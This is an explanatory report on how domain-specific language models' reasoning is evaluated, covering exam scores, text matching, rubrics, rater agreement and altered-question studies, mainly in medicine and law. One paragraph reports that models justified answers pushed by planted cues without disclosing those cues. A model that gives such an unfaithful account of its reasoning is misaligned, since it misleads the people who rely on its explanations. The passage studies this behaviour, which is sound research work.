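# Evaluating the Written Reasoning of Domain-Specific Language Models: Exams, Text Matching, Rubrics and Expert Review

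## What a professional answer contains and what a score can see of it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A domain-specific model is one that its developers have trained, fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower body of text) or packaged for one professional field, such as medicine, law or finance. A typical example is MedGemma, which Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes as a collection of variants of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, with extra training on medical text and images. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) presents such models as starting points for developers to evaluate and adapt, so much of the evaluation falls to whoever adopts them.

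The usual evidence of a domain-specific model's quality is an exam score. MedQA, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. According to The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications*, the larger MedGemma model answered 87.7% of them correctly, against 74.9% for the general model it was built on. The gain suggests that the extra training taught the model some medicine, but it doesn't show what the model would write to a doctor who asked which drug to prescribe and why.

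A model's free-text reasoning is the explanation it gives in its own words to support an answer, a judgement or a piece of advice. People pay doctors, lawyers and accountants partly for such explanations, because they let someone else check the advice and notice when it no longer applies.

### One patient, scored two ways

Consider a constructed case. A 74-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has an attack of gout in her big toe. Her kidneys work at about a quarter of normal capacity. An exam writer might turn her into this item:

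> Which treatment is most appropriate for the attack?
> A. Naproxen
> B. Colchicine, full standard dose
> C. A short course of oral prednisolone
> D. Allopurinol alone

The correct answer is C, prednisolone. Naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, can further damage failing kidneys. Colchicine builds up in the body when the kidneys clear it slowly. Allopurinol helps prevent later attacks but does not treat the current one. Prednisolone, a steroid, relieves the inflammation without those problems, although it raises blood sugar, which matters in a patient with diabetes.

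A multiple-choice score is the share of questions on which the model picks the keyed option. A text-matching score is a number for how closely the model's text resembles a reference text. The strictest version is exact match, where every character has to agree. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and word sequences, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of meaning. For the gout patient, an expert might write this reference:

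> Give a short course of oral prednisolone. Avoid naproxen, because it can worsen her kidney function.

Now suppose that two models each write an answer, and that both would have ticked C.

| | Written answer | Option | Reference words present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Prednisolone by mouth for five days. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen cut the blood supply to kidneys that have little in reserve, and colchicine would accumulate. Steroids raise blood sugar, so test daily. | C | 2 of 16 |
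| Dangerous | Give a short course of oral prednisolone. Keep naproxen for later flares, because it cannot worsen her kidney function. | C | 14 of 16 |

Both models get full marks on the multiple-choice score. The word count, a crude measure similar to ROUGE, strongly favours the dangerous answer, which would have the patient take naproxen at her next attack. The example is contrived, but the weakness it shows is real. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) warns that scores based on overlap may penalise a correct answer for its phrasing. Scores based on meaning, such as BERTScore, handle paraphrase better but can remain insensitive to numbers, names and negations, such as the difference between "can worsen" and "cannot worsen".

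Both kinds of score are popular because they save time and money. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that grading multiple choice is fast, objective and easy to automate, while human experts are too slow and costly for the amount of testing done. Qiao Jin, a physician and medical AI researcher, writes in a blog post that fixed options let researchers measure accuracy without clinical experts. In text matching, once an expert has written the reference answer, a program can compare any number of answers with it, and two laboratories that run the same program on the same answers will get the same score.

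Multiple choice is convenient because it changes the task, as Chandak and colleagues set out formally. Let Q be the question, R the model's response and A(Q) the set of all correct answers to Q. Grading a written response means deciding whether R belongs to A(Q), which is hard because A(Q) is usually large. For example, "prednisolone for five days" and "a brief course of steroids" can both belong to it, along with many other phrasings. A multiple-choice item supplies Q with one correct answer, a, and several wrong ones, and the response earns the mark only if it equals a, which a computer can easily check. But the model now has to recognise a correct answer instead of producing one, and doctors don't get a list of options when they see a patient. A model can also earn marks by luck, and Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, name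 guessing strategies and answer biases as reasons why multiple choice can overestimate clinical ability.

### Justification, context and reasoning

One of the gout answers is better than the other partly because of its justification, meaning that it gives reasons that are true and bear on the conclusion. The one-word answer "prednisolone" gives no reasons, and the dangerous answer gives a false one. In law, justification also requires citing authority. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* that an AI assistant to a judge will convince the public only through its reasoning, including whether it cites provisions that exist and apply. They note that a model can reach the legally correct result by invalid steps.

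An answer should also be sensitive to context, meaning it should fit the facts of the case and change when the relevant facts change. Naproxen could be a reasonable choice if the woman's kidneys were healthy, and a steroid might do harm if the joint were infected. A model that recommends prednisolone to everyone with gout would answer this item correctly but recommend the wrong treatment for many real patients. The sound answer also addresses her diabetes, but text matching gives no credit for this because the expert's reference leaves it out.

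Quality of reasoning is how well the writer derives the conclusion from the facts and professional rules, including whether they weighed the serious alternatives. "Prednisolone, because it reduces inflammation" is true and relevant but poorly reasoned, because naproxen also reduces inflammation and the answer gives no reason to choose prednisolone over it.

Most professional documents are much longer than a prescription, so there is more that a score can fail to measure. For *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists to list what such documents must contain. A summary of a court case for lawyers must cover 26 items, including the cause of action, the statutory or constitutional basis and the remedy sought. A clinical note has 29 items, and a statement of facts for a legal brief has 41. A skilled lawyer can take more than ten hours to summarise one complex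 case. Ruan and colleagues criticise earlier expert-level tests for being built around answers that are easy to grade rather than tasks that resemble the work.

All grading of free-text reasoning is limited by the fact that a model's written explanation need not reflect the computation that produced its answer. McKinney and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers cut short a model's written steps or inserted errors into them, and the final answer often stayed the same. In another, researchers planted cues that biased models towards wrong answers, and the models frequently justified those answers without mentioning the cues. A grader can therefore judge whether an explanation is sound and safe to act on, but this doesn't show whether it describes how the model reached its answer, which arguably matters less to a doctor about to prescribe.

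### Other ways to mark the same answer

Answer matching removes the answer options but keeps the reference answer. A second model decides whether a free-text answer means the same as the reference. Paraphrases are accepted, so both the sound answer and the dangerous one would pass if the reference were "prednisolone".

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's response, often called LLM-as-a-judge. Chandak and colleagues distinguish it from answer matching, in which a model only has to decide whether two answers are equivalent. A judge has traditionally had no reference answer, so it has to determine whether the response is correct, which for the gout patient requires some knowledge of kidneys. Hu and colleagues raise the concern that a model that struggles with legal reasoning may also be poor at judging another model's legal reasoning.

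Experts can also write a rubric in advance. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, each of which a grader marks as met or not met in a response. For example, the sound answer would meet the criterion "Warns that naproxen can harm her kidneys", and the dangerous answer would fail it. Some studies also give graders a rationale, a step-by-step justification by an expert or a model, so that they can compare the response's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

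In a blind comparison, experts choose between responses without knowing who or what wrote them. Experts sometimes disagree, and settling a disagreement through discussion or by asking another expert is called adjudication.

### Validity and reliability

Validity is whether a score measures what people take it to measure. Reliability is whether repeated gradings, or different graders, give the same score. Grading with an answer key is about as reliable as grading can be, because every grader marks the same choice correct. The model may still answer differently on another run. Two physicians reading the sound answer might well disagree over whether it says enough about blood sugar. Their marks would be less reliable than marks from the key but closer to what a hospital wants to know.

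The term "construct validity" comes from psychological testing, which uses tests to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the term to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring procedure. A benchmark is valid to the degree that its score supports claims about the ability in question. For exams, the claim is usually that a model "knows medicine" or "reasons like a physician". George Miller's 1990 pyramid, a scheme from medical education, helps to place such claims. As *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) explains, the pyramid rises from "knows" through "knows how" and "shows how" to "does", which means performance in real practice. A multiple-choice question about a patient tests "knows how" at most.

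*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of how far exam scores carry over to practice. Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question to ten physicians' notes from a large academic hospital in which the doctor's plan contained the drug or diagnosis that answered the question, and ran seven models on both. The model with the best exam accuracy, PMY MedLlama, fell from 0.75 on MedQA to 0.36 on the hospital cases. Llama 3, second from last on the exam at 0.54, came first on the hospital cases with 0.48. When a model had answered an exam question correctly, its probability of being right on the matching hospital cases was between 0.29 and 0.56, depending on the model. The models are now old, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, and, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge, a shared drug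 or diagnosis is a rough guide to whether two cases are alike, so the study is better evidence that such tests are feasible than of how large the gap is today.

Newer figures show the same pattern. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a comparison of general models with two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. On licensing-exam questions, Gemini led with 97.4%, and the two tools scored 89.6% and 88.4%. On open-ended medical conversations, GPT led with 88.0%, and the tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%. The two tests use different scales, so the drop in scores means little by itself. The change of leader matters more, as does the gap between the leader and the better of the two tools, which grew from about 8 points to about 25. When the top score is already 97.4%, an exam can show little difference between the strongest models.

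Exams are still useful. Jin defends them as a screen that takes little effort, arguing that a model scoring below roughly 60% on MedQA should not go on to clinical evaluation, just as a student who fails the licensing exam doesn't get to treat patients. That threshold still separates some small models. The Decoder reports 64.4% for the smallest MedGemma and 50.7% for its general-purpose base model.

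### Measuring agreement

Once people or models do the grading, someone has to check that the graders agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two graders mark alike. It can flatter them. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 criteria:

| | Grader 2: met | Grader 2: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1: met** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Grader 1: not met** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
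| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 criteria, so raw agreement is 0.80. But each of them marks "met" 80% of the time, and two graders who did so at random would often coincide. They would both mark "met" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the criteria and both mark "not met" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 0.68 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that anyone could achieve beyond it:

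kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

These graders' kappa is a little over one third, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Macro-F1 handles the imbalance between classes differently. For each class, F1 is twice the number of criteria that both graders put in that class, divided by the sum of the two graders' totals for it. For "met" this gives 2 × 70 / (80 + 80) = 0.875, and for "not met" 2 × 10 / (20 + 20) = 0.50. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, about 0.69. Because both classes count equally, poor agreement on the rarer "not met" class lowers the average, and in professional work the unmet criteria are often the ones that matter.

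If Grader 2 were replaced by someone who marks every criterion as met without reading, raw agreement with Grader 1 would still be 0.80, but kappa would fall to 0 and macro-F1 to about 0.44. McKinney and colleagues give a similar clinical example, in which 5% of notes document a condition and a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

Kappa is also hard to compare across studies with very different proportions of "met", because it depends on how common each mark is. If the two graders had agreed on 40 "met" and 40 "not met" and disagreed on the other 20, with each grader marking 10 of those "met", raw agreement would again be 0.80, but kappa would be 0.60.

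Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Two graders' scores can correlate perfectly without ever matching, as when one grader always gives two points fewer than the other.

Correlation suits questions about ranking, such as whether a benchmark puts models in the right order. For the seven models in the study by Alaa and colleagues, the correlation between rank on MedQA and rank on the hospital cases works out at about −0.04. Excluding GPT-4, which had missing answers, it is about 0.1. Seven models are too few for a firm estimate, but there is no sign that MedQA put them in the right order.

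### How much evaluation still rests on exams

Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. The most common task was assessing medical knowledge, for example with licensing-exam questions, which 44.5% of the studies did. Question answering was the focus of 84.2% of the studies, 95.4% used accuracy as the main dimension of evaluation, and only 5% used data from real patient care.

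A newer review, the largest so far, is *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to help find and sort 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 (37%) set exam-style tasks, 1,857 (40%) used simulated scenarios, and 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. Nineteen of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials. The two reviews sorted studies into different categories, and the 44.5% in the earlier one covers more than exams, so their figures don't establish that the use of exams has fallen or that the use of real data has risen.

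Highly cited papers rely more heavily on exams. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years used public benchmarks built from medical exams. The pattern can be similar within a single specialty. The *Systematic Review on Large Language Models in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 31 of 60 studies tested accuracy on standardised questions and 22 looked at free-text answers. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 247 studies by what they measured. Accuracy was the most common category, at 57.9%, and studies seldom reported on explainability or verifiability, the categories closest to justification.

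Fewer such counts exist outside medicine. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences. Exact matching appeared in 81.3% of them and was the only metric in 40.7%. Multiple choice appeared in 40.0%, model judges in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Chance-corrected agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between exact matching and human ratings is too wide for that to matter.

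Legal benchmarks follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares ten general benchmarks and finds that all of them emphasise classification, such as sorting contract clauses or predicting judgments. LexEval, which Hu and colleagues consider the most comprehensive test of output accuracy in law, scores its multiple-choice questions by accuracy and its written answers by ROUGE-L. Hu and colleagues want benchmarks to centre on written answers instead, because lawyers mostly reason in prose. But written answers are harder to score, which still favours multiple-choice questions. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, contains 16,493 multiple-choice questions and 117 bar-exam essays, although its developers set out to go beyond choice questions. The essays required a model judge calibrated against the official marking rubrics, while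 the multiple-choice questions needed only an answer key.

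## Experiments that alter multiple-choice questions

A model can pick the right option by working through the case, ruling out weaker options, recognising a phrase or remembering the question from its training data. Researchers try to tell these methods apart by altering exam questions so that one method no longer works, then comparing scores before and after. The table shows four such alterations to the question about the woman with gout.

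| Alteration | What the model sees | What earns the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the correct answer | The question, with "None of the other answers" in place of prednisolone | Choosing "None of the other answers" |
| Withhold the options | The question alone | Writing "prednisolone" or an equivalent |
| Hide the question | The four options alone | Choosing prednisolone |
| Reconstruct the question | The four options alone | Writing a question that tests the same point |

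### Removing the correct answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the altered questions and confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models then answered the original and altered versions of those 68 questions, prompted to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting).

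| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

The article's text attributes three of these falls to the wrong models, so it is safer to rely on its table, which also gives the number of questions behind each percentage. The estimates are rough because they are based on only 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1's fall amounts to six questions, and its 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 19 percentage points.

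Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons should score the same on both. A model that relies on familiar patterns should do worse on the altered version, because the phrase it recognises is gone. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops in score.

The same substitution can be made in any subject. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) used a program to make it in 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and in 950 university-entrance questions that had never been public. On average, 16 models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fell from 86% to 40% on the English version of MMLU, a loss of 46 percentage points, or 53% of its original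 score.

Some models did worse than chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9%. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from exam questions that "none of the others" is a common option but seldom correct. If so, the test measures this habit as well as the ability to answer without relying on a familiar phrase.

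Automatic substitution also can't detect questions that become unsuitable when the correct option is replaced. About a third of the MedQA questions failed the clinician's check in the study by Bedi and colleagues, probably because medical exams often ask for the best option, and the second best may be defensible once the best is removed. If the gout question had offered colchicine at a reduced dose, many doctors would choose that over "None of the other answers". Without a clinician's check, some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable.

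Newer models still have trouble with this test. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan et al., 2026) gave it to 17 models, using MedQA, another exam set and difficult real cases from the medical journal JAMA. When the right answer was missing from a JAMA case, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. The wording of the last option made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in only 25% of cases and "I need assistance" in 20%. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu et al., 2025) found a similar sensitivity, using only questions that the models had already answered correctly. Most of the models kept to the right answer less than 40% of the time when the instructions, rather than the list of options, allowed "none of the above".

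Lasik and colleagues also removed the correct answers from Polish medical exams, and scores fell sharply. Only Med-Phi improved, in Polish but not in English, and they suspect a quirk of the scoring. The most recent repeat of the experiment, *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), tested 23 models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and MedGemma, on 2,382 altered questions. Most had difficulty recognising that the correct answer was missing. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so the result is little guide to how they would perform if they could reason first.

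### Withholding the options

Choosing an answer is easier than producing one. Suppose a model reads about the gout patient and, without seeing the options, would recommend reduced-dose colchicine with 40% probability, prednisolone with 35%, naproxen with 15% and something else with 10%. Reduced-dose colchicine isn't among the exam's four options, so the model picks prednisolone, which is the keyed answer. It gets the mark even though it would most likely have given a different answer to an open question.

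Chandak and colleagues saw this effect in mathematics, where software can check a written answer. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same problems with and without answer options. Its marks on the two versions agreed poorly, and in 85% of the disagreements it chose the right option but did not write the right answer.

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran the largest recent experiment of this kind in medicine, published in November 2026 as *From Small to Large*. They used 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) and MedBullets (practice cases for the US licensing exam). Twelve models answered every question with the options and again without them, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the free-text answers by answer matching. Without the options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and each model's accuracy dropped by between 24 and 40 points.

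| Model | With options (%) | Without options (%) | Fall (points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9 | 57.1 | 27.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4 | 49.9 | 27.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 |

The two medical models' scores fell most. MedGemma 27B scored almost nine points higher than GPT-OSS 20B, a small general-purpose model, with the options and slightly lower without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on the options than general models do. Their MedBullets results don't fit this well, because Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B fell furthest on that test, and MedGemma 4B fell by 28.4 points, which was the average.

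*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) also casts doubt on the idea that medical models depend more on the answer options than general-purpose models do. It tested seven models on 1,035 diagnostic cases, giving the facts over several messages, as in a conversation. Mean accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. On the MedQA cases, MedGemma 27B fell by 11 points, from 75.3% to 64.2%, while the general-purpose GPT-5-mini fell by 19, from 94.4% to 75.0%. MedGemma fell less partly because it started lower. It scored 92.0% on MedQA with options when Nananukul and Kejriwal presented each question in one piece. It therefore remains unclear whether medical models depend more on the options.

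Some of the fall comes from questions that make little sense without their options. One MedMCQA item requires only "the true statement" about a child's lower second molar, but many statements about that tooth are true. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept such questions in. For *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite exam questions in open form and discard those that depended on their options. This left 1,259 of 1,273 MedQA questions but only about 3,000 of 4,183 from MedMCQA. Unanswerable questions may therefore explain a good part of the 36-point fall that Nananukul and Kejriwal found on MedMCQA, but they can't explain much of the 29-point fall on MedQA.

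Results also depend on how answers are graded. In the ReMedQA experiment, large models did somewhat better with answer options, but small models often did better without them. MedGemma 4B averaged about 70% on the open questions, higher than on any multiple-choice version. Cocchieri and colleagues graded more generously, using one model to match each free-text answer to the closest option and a second that could accept an answer matching none of them. A medical expert reviewed 200 of the second model's verdicts and found about 81% fully correct.

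Fang and colleagues also let their grading model see the options, and two physicians who reviewed a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. Nananukul and Kejriwal's grader compared each answer with the key alone. An independent veterinarian agreed with 49 of 50 of its decisions, so it seems to have applied the key accurately. But a grader that applies the key accurately can still reject a reasonable answer, such as reduced-dose colchicine for the gout patient. A fall of 31 points therefore reflects the choice of questions and the strictness of the grading as well as the models.

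### Hiding the question

Chandak and colleagues also did the reverse, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On items it hadn't trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU, against 25% by chance, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, against 10% by chance.

The correct options must therefore differ from the wrong ones in ways that a program can learn. Sometimes the correct option is the odd one out. MMLU-Pro may be especially prone to this problem because its developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong options, and wrong options written by a model may share a recognisable style.

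The experiment shows that MMLU-Pro contains such shortcuts, but not how often ordinary models use them to earn marks. The 41% score came from a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained specifically to find them. When they only prompted the same model to guess from the options, it scored 23%. They also point out that a model that can see the question does not necessarily use an available shortcut.

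Medical exams have the same weakness. Cocchieri and colleagues gave three strong models only the answer options from their medical questions, and the models typically scored 40–50%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Some of that success could come from medical knowledge and reasoning rather than superficial cues. Naproxen, colchicine, prednisolone and allopurinol are all gout treatments, so a doctor who saw only those four options would guess that the patient has gout. The doctor might also infer from the phrase "full standard dose" after colchicine that this dose is too high for the patient, perhaps because of kidney disease, which would also rule out naproxen. The doctor could then choose prednisolone without reading about the patient, but this kind of reasoning is little use in a clinic.

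### Testing for memory

Popular exam benchmarks are public, and their questions are copied across the web. If a model's training data include these questions, a problem called contamination, the model may reproduce memorized answers that it couldn't have worked out.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by showing their twelve models only the options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The grading model accepted a reconstruction if it tested the same point as the original. Success rates ranged from 9.3% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

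Such rates could mean that the models memorized the questions, but a model may also infer a question from its options, as the doctor did with the gout treatments. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. Both runs rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original question. The check is weak because the models had been instructed not to invent patient details in their reconstructions.

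A better check for memorisation was to give the models the first half of each of 180 questions and ask them to write the rest, with and without naming the benchmark. The name should help a model that has memorised the benchmark, but it made almost no difference. Average overlap with the real ending, measured by ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100, was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it.

The models scored higher on questions that they could reconstruct than on those they could not, at 88.4% against 81.0% with the answer options and 62.9% against 48.4% without them. However, easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were no more likely to answer it correctly. Each model failed to reconstruct between 73% and 91% of the questions. A failed reconstruction doesn't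 prove that a question was new to the model, but the 81.0% accuracy on these questions makes it hard to attribute most of the score to memory.

Other researchers compare old questions with new or private ones. Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *PersianMedQA*, tested models on 14 years of Iranian medical exams and found that accuracy held on questions from 2023 and 2024, which were too recent for most of the models to have seen in training. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* compares published questions with newly written ones and finds that accuracy on the two sets is equivalent to within five percentage points. The paper warns that this doesn't rule out contamination, because the new questions test the same textbook knowledge in different words.

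Sánchez Salido and colleagues found signs of contamination, because removing the correct answer hurt models more on the public questions than on the private ones. But the private questions were also slightly easier for the models, and models with higher original scores tended to lose less, which may explain part of the difference. Their comparison of languages doesn't point to contamination either. Models are less likely to have seen a translated question, so contamination should make the drop in scores smaller after translation. On average, the drop was slightly larger for translated questions than for the originals, at 58.4% against 56.9% for MMLU and 50.2% against 49.8% for the private set. Contamination probably raises some exam scores, but none of these tests suggests that it accounts for most of current models' performance.

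### Consistency across rewordings

A model that understands a question should give the same answer however the exam presents it. Cocchieri and colleagues tested 11 models on seven versions of each ReMedQA question, including the original and an open-ended version. In the other five, they removed the option letters, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, put the correct answer last, asked for the three incorrect options, or replaced the correct answer with "None of the provided options".

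They then calculated two scores. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. Both are much lower than ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Mean accuracy over the versions (%) | ReAcc (%) | ReCon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.1 | 8.9 | 17.3 |
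| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical version) | 58.0 | 12.9 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical version) | 52.1 | 3.3 | 6.2 |

One difficult version is enough to lower ReAcc. GPT-5-mini answered only 64.1% of questions correctly when the right option was missing, so its ReAcc could not exceed that. The other six versions together lowered it by only another six points. Most of the model's apparent inconsistency therefore comes from its difficulty with "none of the other answers", not from confusion over letters and numerals. Cocchieri and colleagues also ran each version only once, so variation between runs counts as inconsistency for models that don't always give the same answer.

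Medical training had mixed effects on consistency. The medical models MedGemma and MediPhi were less consistent than the general models they came from, but Med42 was more consistent. The paper nevertheless concludes that medical training brings no gain in reliability.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. When Du and colleagues reordered the options, Qwen3.8-27B changed its answer to 10.3% of the questions, but its accuracy moved by only 0.2 points because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model, changed its answer to 16.6% of the questions.

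Asking for an explanation can change the answer as well. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of the Spanish exam for specialist training, required models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option on 108 questions. Three models scored 4–5 points lower than when they only named an option, and Gemma-3-27B fell from 77% to 62%. An exam score based only on the options a model picks may therefore not apply when the same model has to justify its answers.

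### Whether a fall in score shows a lack of reasoning

Bedi and colleagues treat a lower score on the altered questions as a sign of pattern matching, which assumes that the altered questions are no harder for someone who reasons well. But a doctor needs to be confident about only one drug to choose prednisolone in the original gout question, while choosing "None of the other answers" requires confidence that naproxen, colchicine and allopurinol are all wrong. A person could reason soundly about the patient and still hesitate over one of them.

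People also find it harder to recall an answer than to recognise it, so doctors would probably lose marks too if an exam withheld its options. Neither Bedi and colleagues nor Nananukul and Kejriwal gave their altered questions to doctors, so their results don't show how many marks doctors would lose, or how much of a 31-point fall is peculiar to language models. Wen and colleagues expect people to do well on most altered questions, because people are better at applying knowledge than at retaining it, but they didn't test this. They also note that exam habits could mislead people when "none of the above" appears.

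*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests physicians as well as models on 100 multiple-choice questions that suggest a familiar answer but contain a detail that rules it out. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The physicians still missed a third of the questions, which a panel had considered reasonable for a new medical graduate. Since physicians also make errors on unfamiliar questions, such errors don't prove an absence of reasoning. The models in the study are now almost two years old, so its ranking of doctors above models may no longer hold.

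Success on an altered question is easier to interpret than failure. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 correctly chose "None of the other answers" 83.8% of the time. It can't have recognised the original answer, because that answer had been removed, and a model that relied on recognition alone would have scored at or below chance. It must have been able to reject the wrong options, which requires at least some application of medical knowledge. Accuracy fell less for models trained to reason, which suggests that this ability varies by degree and that training can improve it.

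The drops in accuracy still matter in practice. When a doctor asks which of three diagnoses is most likely, the right one may not be among them. A model that picks one anyway could delay the correct treatment, whether it does so because of poor reasoning or a learned tendency to avoid "none of the above".

However, the mark in all these experiments still depends on the final answer, not the reasoning. A model that rejected naproxen for the gout patient because it misclassified the drug as an antibiotic would get full credit both for choosing "None of the other answers" and for writing "prednisolone" without the options.

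### What multiple choice remains good for

Wen and colleagues, like Jin, would keep multiple choice as a first screen to narrow a long list of models to those worth testing further. Cocchieri and colleagues call multiple choice necessary but not sufficient.

The results of Nananukul and Kejriwal support using multiple-choice questions for rough rankings. Across their twelve models, the correlation between rank with the options and rank without them is about 0.91, and both rankings have the same top four models in the same order. Most of the disagreement comes from the two medical models, which multiple choice overrated. Among the general-purpose models alone, the correlation is 0.99. Fang and colleagues found the opposite error on MedQA, where MedGemma 27B ranked fourth of seven models with the options and second without them. Multiple-choice rankings are therefore not a reliable basis for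 choosing between a medical model and a general one.

Small differences between leading models mean little. In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, all twelve models correctly answered the same 47% of the multiple-choice questions, so almost half the exam could not distinguish between them. All twelve missed another 107 questions, some of which may have faulty answer keys. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys and, after a second check, judged 65 of the 107 keys to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. No clinician has confirmed those judgements, but they are a reason to distrust a lead of one or two points.

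Nananukul and Kejriwal would keep the existing exams but add private questions, release new ones on a regular schedule and report results separately for questions newer than a model's training data. They would also withhold the answer options. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since generating the twelve models' answers cost about $61 for the multiple-choice questions and $19 for the open ones. Using a model to grade the open answers and the reconstructed questions cost about $105 in total.

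## Studies that compare text-matching scores with expert ratings

Text-matching scores have an advantage over exam scores because they can cover a model's explanation as well as its final answer. Researchers test whether these scores track the quality of the explanation by asking experts to rate the same responses and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores.

Much published work relies on these scores. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 113 studies of medical text generation from 2018 to 2024. ROUGE appeared in 74 of them, BLEU in 60 and BERTScore in 20. Only 36 had people rate the text on a numerical scale.

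### How the scores work

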